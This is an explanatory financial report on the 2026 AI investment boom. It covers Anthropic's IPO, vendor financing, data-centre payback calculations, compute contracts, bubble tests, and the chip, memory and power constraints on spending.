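Anthropic's shares were volatile after its IPO. They opened at $111.50, closed the day at $97.17, and first closed below the offer price on 24 November, at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. They touched $73.85 the next day. By 3 December they had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

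None of these price movements changed how much money Anthropic had, because a company receives the offer price once and investors then trade the shares with one another. But the share price does affect the company's next sale of shares, as well as other companies that want to list. The newly sold shares make up about 11% of Anthropic's issued shares, and at half the price it would have had to sell twice as many to raise the same sum. Hindustan Times described the weak first week as bad news for OpenAI, which hopes to list in 2027.

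Anthropic's stock market listing left it with about $230 billion in cash, even before the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The company has indicated that it probably won't raise equity again in the foreseeable future, partly because a public company can borrow more easily. But the cash covers only about a quarter of the $900 billion it plans to spend on computing infrastructure by 2045, so the rest would have to come from customers and lenders.

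### Why capital costs some companies more

The cost of capital is the yearly return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. If debt makes up a share s of its funding, and taxes are ignored, the cost is:

r = s · r_debt + (1 − s) · r_equity

Suppose a large technology company gets a quarter of its funding from debt at 5% and the rest from shareholders who expect a 9% return. Its cost of capital is 8%. If a specialist data-centre company gets three-quarters of its funding from debt at 10% and the rest from shareholders who expect an 18% return, its cost of capital is 12%.

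Lenders charge more when they expect larger losses. If they estimate a 4% chance each year that a borrower will default, and expect to lose 60% of their money if it does, they need an extra 2.4 percentage points of interest to break even. The price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays the holder if a borrower defaults, is a market measure of this risk. In late October 2026, Microsoft's five-year swaps were the cheapest among the largest technology companies. The cost of insuring Meta's debt had reached a record high, and CNA also reported recent stress at CoreWeave, whose business is almost entirely renting out AI computing power.

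Microsoft is a safer borrower than a specialist data-centre company because it can repay its debts even if a data centre loses money. Its operating income was $45.9 billion in one quarter, most of it from established products. If Microsoft and a specialist each built a $10 billion data centre, and each centre's yearly income before interest fell from $1.5 billion to $700 million, Microsoft would lose less than half a per cent of its annual operating income. The specialist, with $7.5 billion of debt at 10%, would owe $750 million a year in interest, and the centre's income wouldn't cover it.

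A higher cost of capital raises the price that a data centre must charge. For an asset that costs K and lasts n years, the yearly payment that recovers the cost and gives investors a return of r is:

K · r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

With an 8% cost of capital, $1 billion of chips that last five years must bring in $250 million a year to recover the investment. At 12%, they must bring in $277 million, or 11% more. For a $1 billion building that lasts 20 years, the annual amount rises from $102 million to $134 million, or 31% more. A higher cost of capital therefore makes buildings and power equipment much less attractive but has a smaller effect on chips. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips and storage.

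For companies that sell shares, the effect can be much larger, because share prices depend on profits far in the future. In the textbook formula V = c / (r − g), with growth (g) of 6%, raising the required return (r) from 10% to 11% lowers a company's value (V) from 25 to 20 times next year's payment (c). The company would then have to sell a quarter more shares to raise the same amount. The rising interest rates described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* could slow AI investment in this way even if customers pay the same amount.

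### When suppliers fund their own customers

Circular financing gives a developer money that other investors might not provide, or might provide only at a higher cost. It also makes the supplier's accounts harder to interpret. For example, a chip maker might buy $10 billion of new shares in a customer, which then spends all the money on the chip maker's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make.

| Step | Chip maker's accounts | Customer's accounts |
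|---|---|---|
| Chip maker buys the shares | Cash falls by $10 billion; investments rise by $10 billion | Cash and share capital rise by $10 billion |
| Customer buys the chips | Revenue of $10 billion, production cost of $2.5 billion | Cash falls by $10 billion; equipment rises by $10 billion |
| Result | Gross profit of $7.5 billion, $10 billion of shares, $2.5 billion less cash | $10 billion of chips and no sales yet |

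The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no money has come in from outside the two companies. Buying the shares doesn't reduce its profit, because accountants treat the purchase as exchanging one asset for another. In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for shares with a stated value of $10 billion.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how much the customer's own customers pay. If they pay $4 billion a year for services and the equipment costs $1 billion a year to run, the customer has $15 billion after running costs over the chips' five-year life. That covers the price of the chips plus a return, so the deal is ordinary vendor finance, much like a car maker lending to buyers who can afford the repayments.

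If end users pay just $1.5 billion a year, only $2.5 billion remains after five years. The shares are then worth at most that much, and the chip maker must eventually record a loss of at least $7.5 billion, which erases the entire gross profit on the sale. But the revenue appeared in the first year, and the loss may come several years later in a different part of the accounts. Until then, an investor looking at chip sales would think demand was much stronger than end users' payments could support.

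Anthropic's listing included a deal of exactly this size. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy $10 billion of the $26 billion of shares that went to suppliers. The other buyers were Google, Microsoft, the chip companies AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for several of them. Anthropic can now spend some of the money on the suppliers' products.

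Three features make this look more like ordinary vendor finance. First, the suppliers paid the same price as the public, $83 a share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since outside investors may have been willing to pay that much partly because the suppliers were buying too. Second, orders were nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, so Anthropic could probably have found other buyers. Third, the $26 billion equals less than five months of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so paying customers already support a large business.

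Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and also sells it computing power. Its ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026), or about 11% of its total. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion. If most of Microsoft's $10 billion was payment for computing, OpenAI paid one supplier about as much as it received from all its customers, and investors had to cover its other costs. Even if none of that money came from Microsoft, its sales to OpenAI would still depend on OpenAI's ability to keep raising capital.

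Owning part of a customer also affects a supplier's reported profit. Microsoft's net income rose by 32% in the quarter, but by only 18% excluding its OpenAI investment, which had reduced profit by $3.1 billion a year earlier and added $0.2 billion this time. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, its quarterly operating income had risen from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net income had fallen slightly, mainly because the gain didn't recur. Such changes in profit are a poor measure of how much customers paid for computing.

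The main argument for these deals is that demand is real and supply is short. Jesse Cohen, an analyst at Investing.com, cited Microsoft's results as evidence that demand still exceeds supply. Amazon reports that the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier. Most of these companies don't depend on chip makers for money. Suppliers also know more than most investors about whether a developer is using its equipment. Without these deals, a developer with an uncertain future might have to pay much more for capital.

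Critics such as Tom's Hardware reply that too little of the revenue comes from outside the industry. A shortage of chips doesn't settle the matter, because investment from suppliers can create some of the orders that cause the shortage. Even when chips are so scarce that they would sell anyway, a chip maker might fund a buyer because it expects the buyer's shares to rise in value or wants to keep the buyer from switching to a rival's chips. In both cases, the chip maker takes on more risk from the same customer. If that customer fails, the chip maker in the example loses both its $10 billion investment and the customer's future orders.

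The critics' case is stronger for OpenAI, which appears to need investors' money to pay for its computing, than for Anthropic, whose revenue already exceeds its compute bill. Published accounts can't show how much either company would have spent without its suppliers' investment. To show this, suppliers would have to disclose how much of their revenue comes from companies they have funded, and how much those companies earn from customers with no stake in the arrangement.

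## Whether the spending can pay for itself

A data centre pays for itself if customers' payments cover the cost of running it, the cost of the equipment as it ages, and a return for the investors who financed it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, turn this into a condition that AI revenue must meet each year:

revenue ≥ capex / L + running costs + rK

L is the number of years the equipment stays useful, K is the capital invested and r is the cost of capital. The first term is depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the equipment's life. If running costs always take the same share of revenue and leave a margin m, the condition becomes:

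revenue ≥ (capex / L + rK) / m

The four hyperscalers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Suppose 60% of this buys chips and 40% pays for buildings that last 20 years. Suppose also that investors require an annual return of 10% on the value of these assets at the start of the year, and that 60 cents of each dollar of revenue remains after paying for electricity, staff and maintenance.

| $ billion in the first year | Five-year chips | Three-year chips |
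|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on $444 billion of chips | 88.8 | 148.0 |
| Depreciation on $296 billion of buildings | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 10% return on $740 billion | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Needed after running costs | 177.6 | 236.8 |
| Revenue needed at a 60% margin | 296 | 395 |

If chips last five years, the revenue needed for a 10% return falls from $296 billion in the first year to $279 billion in the second, because investors have less capital tied up as the equipment loses value. A shortfall in sales mainly reduces the return. If first-year revenue is a third lower than needed and running costs fall in proportion, the owners still cover depreciation but earn 2% instead of 10%.

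Each year's spending adds to the total. If the companies spend $740 billion every year, they need revenue of about $1.3 trillion in the fifth year with five-year chips, and about $1.2 trillion with three-year chips. The second figure is lower because the oldest chips are no longer in the accounts. But a shorter chip life reduces the amount of computing that the same budget can sustain. The companies have three years' purchases in service instead of five, so each year's batch of chips has to earn 57% more.

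*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI accounts for about 75% of capital spending at the hyperscalers and Oracle. Counting only that share lowers the first-year requirement to $222 billion with five-year chips and $296 billion with three-year chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Only part of that reaches the owners of the equipment. If developers spend 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, which is roughly Anthropic's share, end users have to pay them $370 billion for the owners to receive $222 billion. But the owners also rent AI chips to many other companies and use them in their own advertising and search businesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US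 Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that the hyperscalers don't separate AI from the rest of their cloud revenue and profit, so outsiders can't add up what the owners earn from all these uses.

A company may also knowingly accept a poor return. Wang and Chen describe hyperscalers' capex as partly defensive, since a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose existing customers. Defensive spending can be sensible, but it means that high capex is weak evidence that the companies expect high profits from AI.

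### How long chips stay useful

A chip that still works can become too expensive to run. Suppose an old chip does 100 units of work an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. A new chip does 300 units an hour and costs $3.60 an hour, including its purchase price, so competition pushes the price of a unit down to 1.2 cents. The old chip now earns $1.20 an hour. That may be far too little to recover what its owner paid, but it exceeds the running cost, so the owner keeps it on. If the next generation cuts the price to 0.9 cents, the old chip earns 90 cents an hour, which is less than it costs to run, and the owner switches it off.

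When computing is scarce, customers bid its price above the full cost of new chips, which keeps old chips profitable for longer. Owners can also keep old chips in use by moving them to easier work, such as running small models or jobs that can wait until night. Other changes could shorten a chip's useful life. Wang and Chen warn that existing chips could become less suitable if the design of AI models changes or if companies shift to more specialised hardware for serving customers. A data centre with a limited power supply may also replace working chips early because new ones do more computing with the same electricity.

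Companies have to assume a useful life for this hardware in their accounts before they know how long it will stay useful. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. These choices affect reported profit but not cash. On the $444 billion of chips in the example, assuming five years instead of three raises yearly profit before tax by $59 billion. If the chips last only three years, the owners must later write off the remaining value.

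Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, conclude that new data centres would recover their cost quickly at the usage rates and chip rental prices of early 2026. They expect the services these centres sell to add about as much to American GDP within a few quarters as the investment did. Their calculation assumes that usage and prices stay at those levels, and they see frequent reinvestment and uncertain demand as risks over the following years.

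There is less evidence on resale value, but a recent deal shows how much protection lenders wanted. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

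Under its guarantee, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion on the $63 billion deal, roughly what it would pay if the equipment fetched nothing. The guarantee doesn't imply that this will happen. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to offer such terms to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own customers' financing. But the type of chip affects the risk. Broadcom makes Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, which the ratings agency KBRA considers harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them.

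Better software can make up for some of the lost value. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft studied an hour of peak traffic in which requests of very different lengths competed for the same chips. Sending short, medium and long requests to separate groups of chips roughly halved the number of chips needed. An owner with enough customers could therefore sell about twice as much work from the same equipment. But prices are falling, and St. Amant and colleagues argue that costs must fall at least as fast for the return to hold steady.

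### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Developers sign long contracts for much of this capacity, which shifts some of the risk from its owners to the developers. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose by over 70% in five weeks, partly because Anthropic signed new deals and partly because the totals cover different things.

| Source of the figure | Total ($ billion) | What it covers |
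|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus reported on 29 September | At least 518 | Deals with six partners, mostly over seven to ten years |
| Later draft prospectus | Over 600 | Cloud and computing deals, about 450 of it non-cancellable |
| MarketWatch estimate, 26 October | Up to 807 | Firm commitments and possible spending combined |
| Amended prospectus, 2 November | 895 | Purchases and leases through 2045 |

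About 80% of the $518 billion for Anthropic's AI buildout was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The agreements with Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for almost exactly that share. Most of the rest was up to $84.5 billion for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

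The later draft added $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented through smaller cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The 80% share does not apply to the $895 billion, which has a different basis. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* similarly warns about comparing the first draft with MarketWatch's estimate.

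Payments due soon are much smaller than these totals. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, but about half of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before going public.

Anthropic's computing bill will grow as suppliers deliver more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the equipment has been delivered. To pay that while keeping computing at 60% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $172 billion a year, or 2.1 times its October run rate of $81 billion. Sales would reach that level in two quarters at the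 third quarter's growth rate of 47%, or in two years at 10% a quarter.

Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to whether its spending can pay for itself, because they mostly reflect the rising value of its convertible notes. According to Hindustan Times, the resulting charge was already $34.3 billion in 2025. The operating result excludes this charge.

| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
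|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | About −8 | −42 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | −80.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was about $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue, while its net loss was $104 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, when spending on computing rose faster than sales.

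OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It lost nearly $21 billion on operations in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to a column on the Bulgarian news site Fakti. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from roughly $1.50 to $1.09 in a single quarter, but costs rose by about $4.2 billion and revenue by only about $3.3 billion, so the total loss still grew.

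OpenAI's commitments are harder to estimate because it does not publish accounts. Its best-known plan is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme. OpenAI is expected to share the cost with the investors SoftBank and MGX and the cloud company Oracle, so its own obligation under the plan is smaller than the total.

### Do share prices show a bubble?

An asset is in a bubble when its price exceeds what its future payments can justify and buyers rely on selling it to someone else for more. Wang and Chen propose five kinds of evidence for judging whether this applies to AI:

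- how much each company's business really depends on AI
- its value based on expected cash flows
- whether its share price is growing explosively
- hype and the pace of new share sales
- whether capex is likely to pay for itself

They call AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They base this on their reading of evidence published up to May 2026, and they collected no new data and ran no statistical tests.

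| Part of the industry | What supports prices | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High sales and margins while supply is short | Customers order more than they need during a shortage |
| Cloud platforms | Established customers and strong finances | Defensive spending earns a low return |
| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and electricity | Loans outlast the useful life of the equipment |
| AI developers | Fast-growing use | Models become commodities; private valuations are opaque |
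| Applications | Tools built into customers' daily work | Customers can switch easily |

Wang and Chen hypothesize that the signs of a bubble were strongest in highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They also suggest that the large listed infrastructure companies had much firmer support from actual revenue. This ranking is plausible, but they leave it for others to test, and the private companies ranked highest have no daily share prices to test it on.

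Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, did run tests, on daily share prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. Their method estimates how strongly today's price depends on yesterday's:

x_t = μ + δx_(t−1) + short-run terms + noise

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If δ is above 1, increases lead to further increases, and at 1.01 a gap between the price and its starting path doubles in about 70 trading days. An older version of the test assumes that prices are equally volatile at all times, so it can wrongly classify a volatile period as a bubble. It flagged 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026. The new version allows for changing volatility and flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

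The test gives a false alarm about one time in ten, so chance alone would account for roughly one of the six. Episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and had not ended when the data stopped in 2026, while Nvidia's ended in September 2024. The test found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole after 2020. It can detect one in the index, since it dates the dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

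Explosive growth in share prices may be justified if profits are about to grow explosively too. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated share prices in an economy that adopts a major new technology and has no bubble. A widely used bubble test, meant to give false alarms 5% of the time, found a bubble in 93% to 100% of the simulations.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's movement could be explained by productivity, technology investment and patents, and tested only the remainder for explosive growth. The remainder was explosive from December 1999 to March 2000, during the dot-com boom, but not during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. This correction may remove too much, because a bubble can fund investment and patents. They therefore treat the result for the AI rally as a limit on how large a bubble could be. They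 also found signs of explosive growth in Apple and Tesla shares that don't show up in the index.

The two sets of tests give the same result for the index but don't rule out bubbles in individual companies. Neither covers the autumn of 2026. They also don't show whether data centres will pay for themselves, since Alphabet's share price can be reasonable because of its large advertising business, even if its AI chips never recover their cost.

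### How much the contracts guarantee

The first argument for the spending is that these contracts bind customers to pay data-centre owners for years ahead, a guarantee that builders in many earlier booms lacked. Anthropic maintains that customers want more computing than it can supply, and its figures are consistent with that. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could, in principle, cut research to meet its obligations.

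But the $2.08 may be unusually favorable, because Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In 2026 it was earning unexpectedly high revenue from equipment it had ordered when it was much smaller. The company warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it, and this may already have begun in the third quarter. Cutting research is also less practical than it looks, because rivals' new releases make older AI models less valuable, as in Zhang and Zhang's model.

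The more basic weakness is that many of Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitments. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic has since become less dependent on any single customer, but its payment obligations still run for a decade or more, and it relies on sales that customers can end much sooner to meet them.

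Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if its sales disappointed. The company may pay Broadcom part of its lease bill with up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes the company will earn an investment-grade rating and borrow in the ordinary way, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

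By a rough calculation, Anthropic's contracts would protect its suppliers during a pause in growth, but not against a lasting fall in what customers pay. Suppose its revenue stays at $81 billion while the five largest deals cost $103 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing take about 19% of revenue, or $15 billion, which leaves the company $37 billion short each year before it pays salaries. The roughly $230 billion it held after its listing would cover that shortfall for about six years. If revenue fell by half, the money would last a little over three years, less than half the length of the Google and Amazon agreements. Suppliers that depend on OpenAI have less protection, because OpenAI needs new money from investors even while its sales are growing by almost half in a quarter.

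## Turning money into chips, power and data centres

Data-centre owners can't always spend money as fast as they raise it. According to UDN, Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $5 billion below the $50 billion it had expected, because other companies were late delivering cloud capacity it had ordered. Even when equipment arrives on time, the compute a dollar buys depends on how scarce chips are and how good the latest ones are. The elasticity of compute with respect to capital can therefore fall well below 1 when everyone buys at once.

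### From a chip design to a working data centre

A company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD first designs the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the logic and memory into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

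Finished chips go into servers, which need a building with a grid connection and enough power stations to supply it. The lead times for these differ enormously.

| Stage | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Making logic dies | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Obtaining high-bandwidth memory | At least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Advanced packaging | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Bringing new servers into production | About a month for hyperscalers with Nvidia's latest system |
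| Land, power and building shell | Often two to three years |

Epoch AI estimated the times for chips. The stages overlap, so a chip takes about 16 weeks in total. The estimate for land, power and buildings comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. At that pace, a company that chooses a new site at the end of 2026 will open it in 2028 or 2029, probably with chips that are not yet on sale.

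Sixteen weeks is enough only if the factories have spare capacity. Once they are full, more output requires new production lines. TSMC could package about 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. Despite this nearly fivefold increase, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply in 2025.

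### Why twice the money buys less than twice the compute

If chip factories are full, buyers with more money bid against one another for the same chips. In this example, each chip costs $10,000 to make. Spending doubles, and the price of a chip rises by a quarter.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Price per chip | $25,000 | $31,250 |
| Chips bought | 400,000 | 640,000 |
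| Seller's gross profit | $6 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Seller's gross margin | 60% | 68% |

If spending on chips doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and the price per chip rises 25%, buyers get 1.6 times as many chips (2 / 1.25). Of the additional $10 billion, $6 billion pays for 240,000 more chips at the old price, and the other $4 billion covers the price increase on all 640,000.

The general result depends on how strongly supply responds to price. If a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to supply η% more, then the quantity Q varies as P^η. Spending S is price times quantity, so it varies as P^(1 + η), which gives:

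Q ∝ S^(η/(1 + η))

In the example η is about 2.1, so the elasticity of compute to spending is 0.68. If factories can't expand at all, η is 0 and the extra money only raises prices. If there are several years to build new factories, η is much larger and the elasticity approaches 1. The same increase in spending therefore buys more compute when it comes gradually.

The single loop has a strength of 1.2 if compute purchases rise one-for-one with spending. With an elasticity of 0.68, its strength falls to 0.81, which is too low for growth to accelerate through this loop alone. This correction applies mainly to the industry as a whole, not to a single developer.

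### Who has gained from the shortage

Nvidia's accounts are the best public record of how much money is going into AI chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. But revenue measures what customers spent, which could double without Nvidia shipping more chips.

Nvidia's gross margin suggests that this didn't happen. It rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year, so the cost of producing $100 of sales fell from $26.60 to $25.20. If the mix of products had stayed the same, prices would have risen by only about 6% relative to costs. Most of the additional money must have gone on more hardware, more expensive components, or both.

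Memory makers have gained more from the shortage. SK Hynix's revenue grew by 198% in early 2026, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Nvidia is now absorbing part of the rise in component costs because it is honouring the prices in existing orders. It expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If prices and products stay the same, that implies a rise of about 13% in its cost per unit sold.

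Nvidia plans to raise prices for fiscal 2028, when it expects a margin of 72–73%. It hasn't disclosed by how much, but an increase of about 4% would be enough to reach that margin if costs rose no further. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* mentions that memory costs have already raised AI server prices by more than 15% in some cases. After a 15% increase, a fixed budget buys 13% fewer servers.

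A boom can raise a chip manufacturer's profits even if customers pay the same price, because a full factory spreads its fixed costs over more wafers. *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin rose 2.8 percentage points in a quarter to 62.3%, mainly because of lower costs, a favourable exchange rate and fuller use of its factories.

### Promising to buy components years ahead

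Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next. Most of the latest increase came from multi-year memory purchases. Of the total, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that.

Such promises can persuade suppliers to build. For example, a memory maker might be considering a $20 billion factory that would earn $6 billion a year during a shortage and $2 billion a year afterwards. If the shortage lasts five years, the factory earns $30 billion. If it ends after two, the factory earns only $18 billion over the same five years and fails to recover its cost, so a cautious company would not build. If Nvidia commits to paying shortage prices for all five years, the memory maker can build safely. But if the shortage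 ends after two years, Nvidia overpays by $4 billion in each of the remaining three.

The risk of weak demand has moved from the memory maker to Nvidia. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, says the company may go further and pay its suppliers in advance. Other buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

An order for output that would be produced anyway only changes who gets it. Nvidia's purchases have limited its rivals' access to manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The article cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00–3.30 per gigabit for its newest high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and other large customers $3.70–4.10. At the midpoints, those customers would pay 24% more than Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't disclose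 how much of the $390 billion pays for new factories and how much reserves capacity in existing ones.

The $203 billion due in fiscal 2028 is 1.7 times Nvidia's yearly cost of sales at the third-quarter rate. If sales stopped growing and component costs stayed the same, Nvidia would have to buy about $86 billion of components it didn't need that year. If revenue grew by 75%, as Nvidia expects, it would need most or all of those components. Huang reportedly worried in August about how much Nvidia had promised to buy while large cloud companies were turning to other chips.

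Nvidia has also taken on risk for buildings and power. It could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees, of which $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio. The campus will have about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in nine buildings, which will be filled almost entirely with Nvidia equipment and leased to OpenAI for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that each guarantee starts only when its building is ready and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. The first will start in fiscal 2029. Nvidia has paid nothing under its guarantees so far.

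The guarantees help get sites built that lenders would otherwise be reluctant to finance. But they could become costly at the same time as the component orders. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, it presumably couldn't buy many chips either, and Nvidia would owe money on the buildings while still having to take the memory it had ordered.

### Memory is the tightest constraint for now

The bottleneck in chip production has moved at least once during the boom. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that advanced packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the limit. All three memory makers were effectively sold out by May 2026.

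Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Some of that increase came from chips that carry more memory, so cost shares alone don't prove a shortage. The stronger evidence is that buyers are committing to purchases years ahead. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). Nvidia expects memory to remain a bottleneck until its fiscal year ends in January 2028, according to CIO Dive.

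Logic dies have been easier to get because AI uses a small part of the supply. The four big chip designers took about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, compared with over 90% of high-bandwidth memory. They can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but for memory they can mostly only outbid one another until someone builds another production line. In the formula above, η is therefore higher for logic than for memory. That advantage will shrink as AI takes a larger share, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

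AI's demand for memory is already hurting other industries, since the same companies supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. In June 2026, American trade associations, including those of carmakers and medical device manufacturers, appealed to the government to address the shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

Nvidia's supply appears to be a tighter limit than power. If buyers lacked the power to run their chips, they would cut their orders, and unsold chips would pile up at Nvidia. Instead, Kress says that demand exceeds supply, and Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is "a supply-constrained outlook", according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, but its customers' deployments also suggest that power isn't holding them back. They brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month,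 half the time the previous generation took, so the largest of them evidently had powered buildings ready.

The bottleneck can differ from one company to another. Microsoft's capacity could have been late because it lacked chips, a building or a grid connection. A company that didn't secure sites two or three years ago may have nowhere to install more chips today, even if SK Hynix produces more memory.

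### Power needs grow with spending

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Each year, new chips do about 40% more computation per watt. But computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on chips still buys equipment that draws about as much power as before. Doubling annual spending on chips therefore doubles the new power capacity they need.

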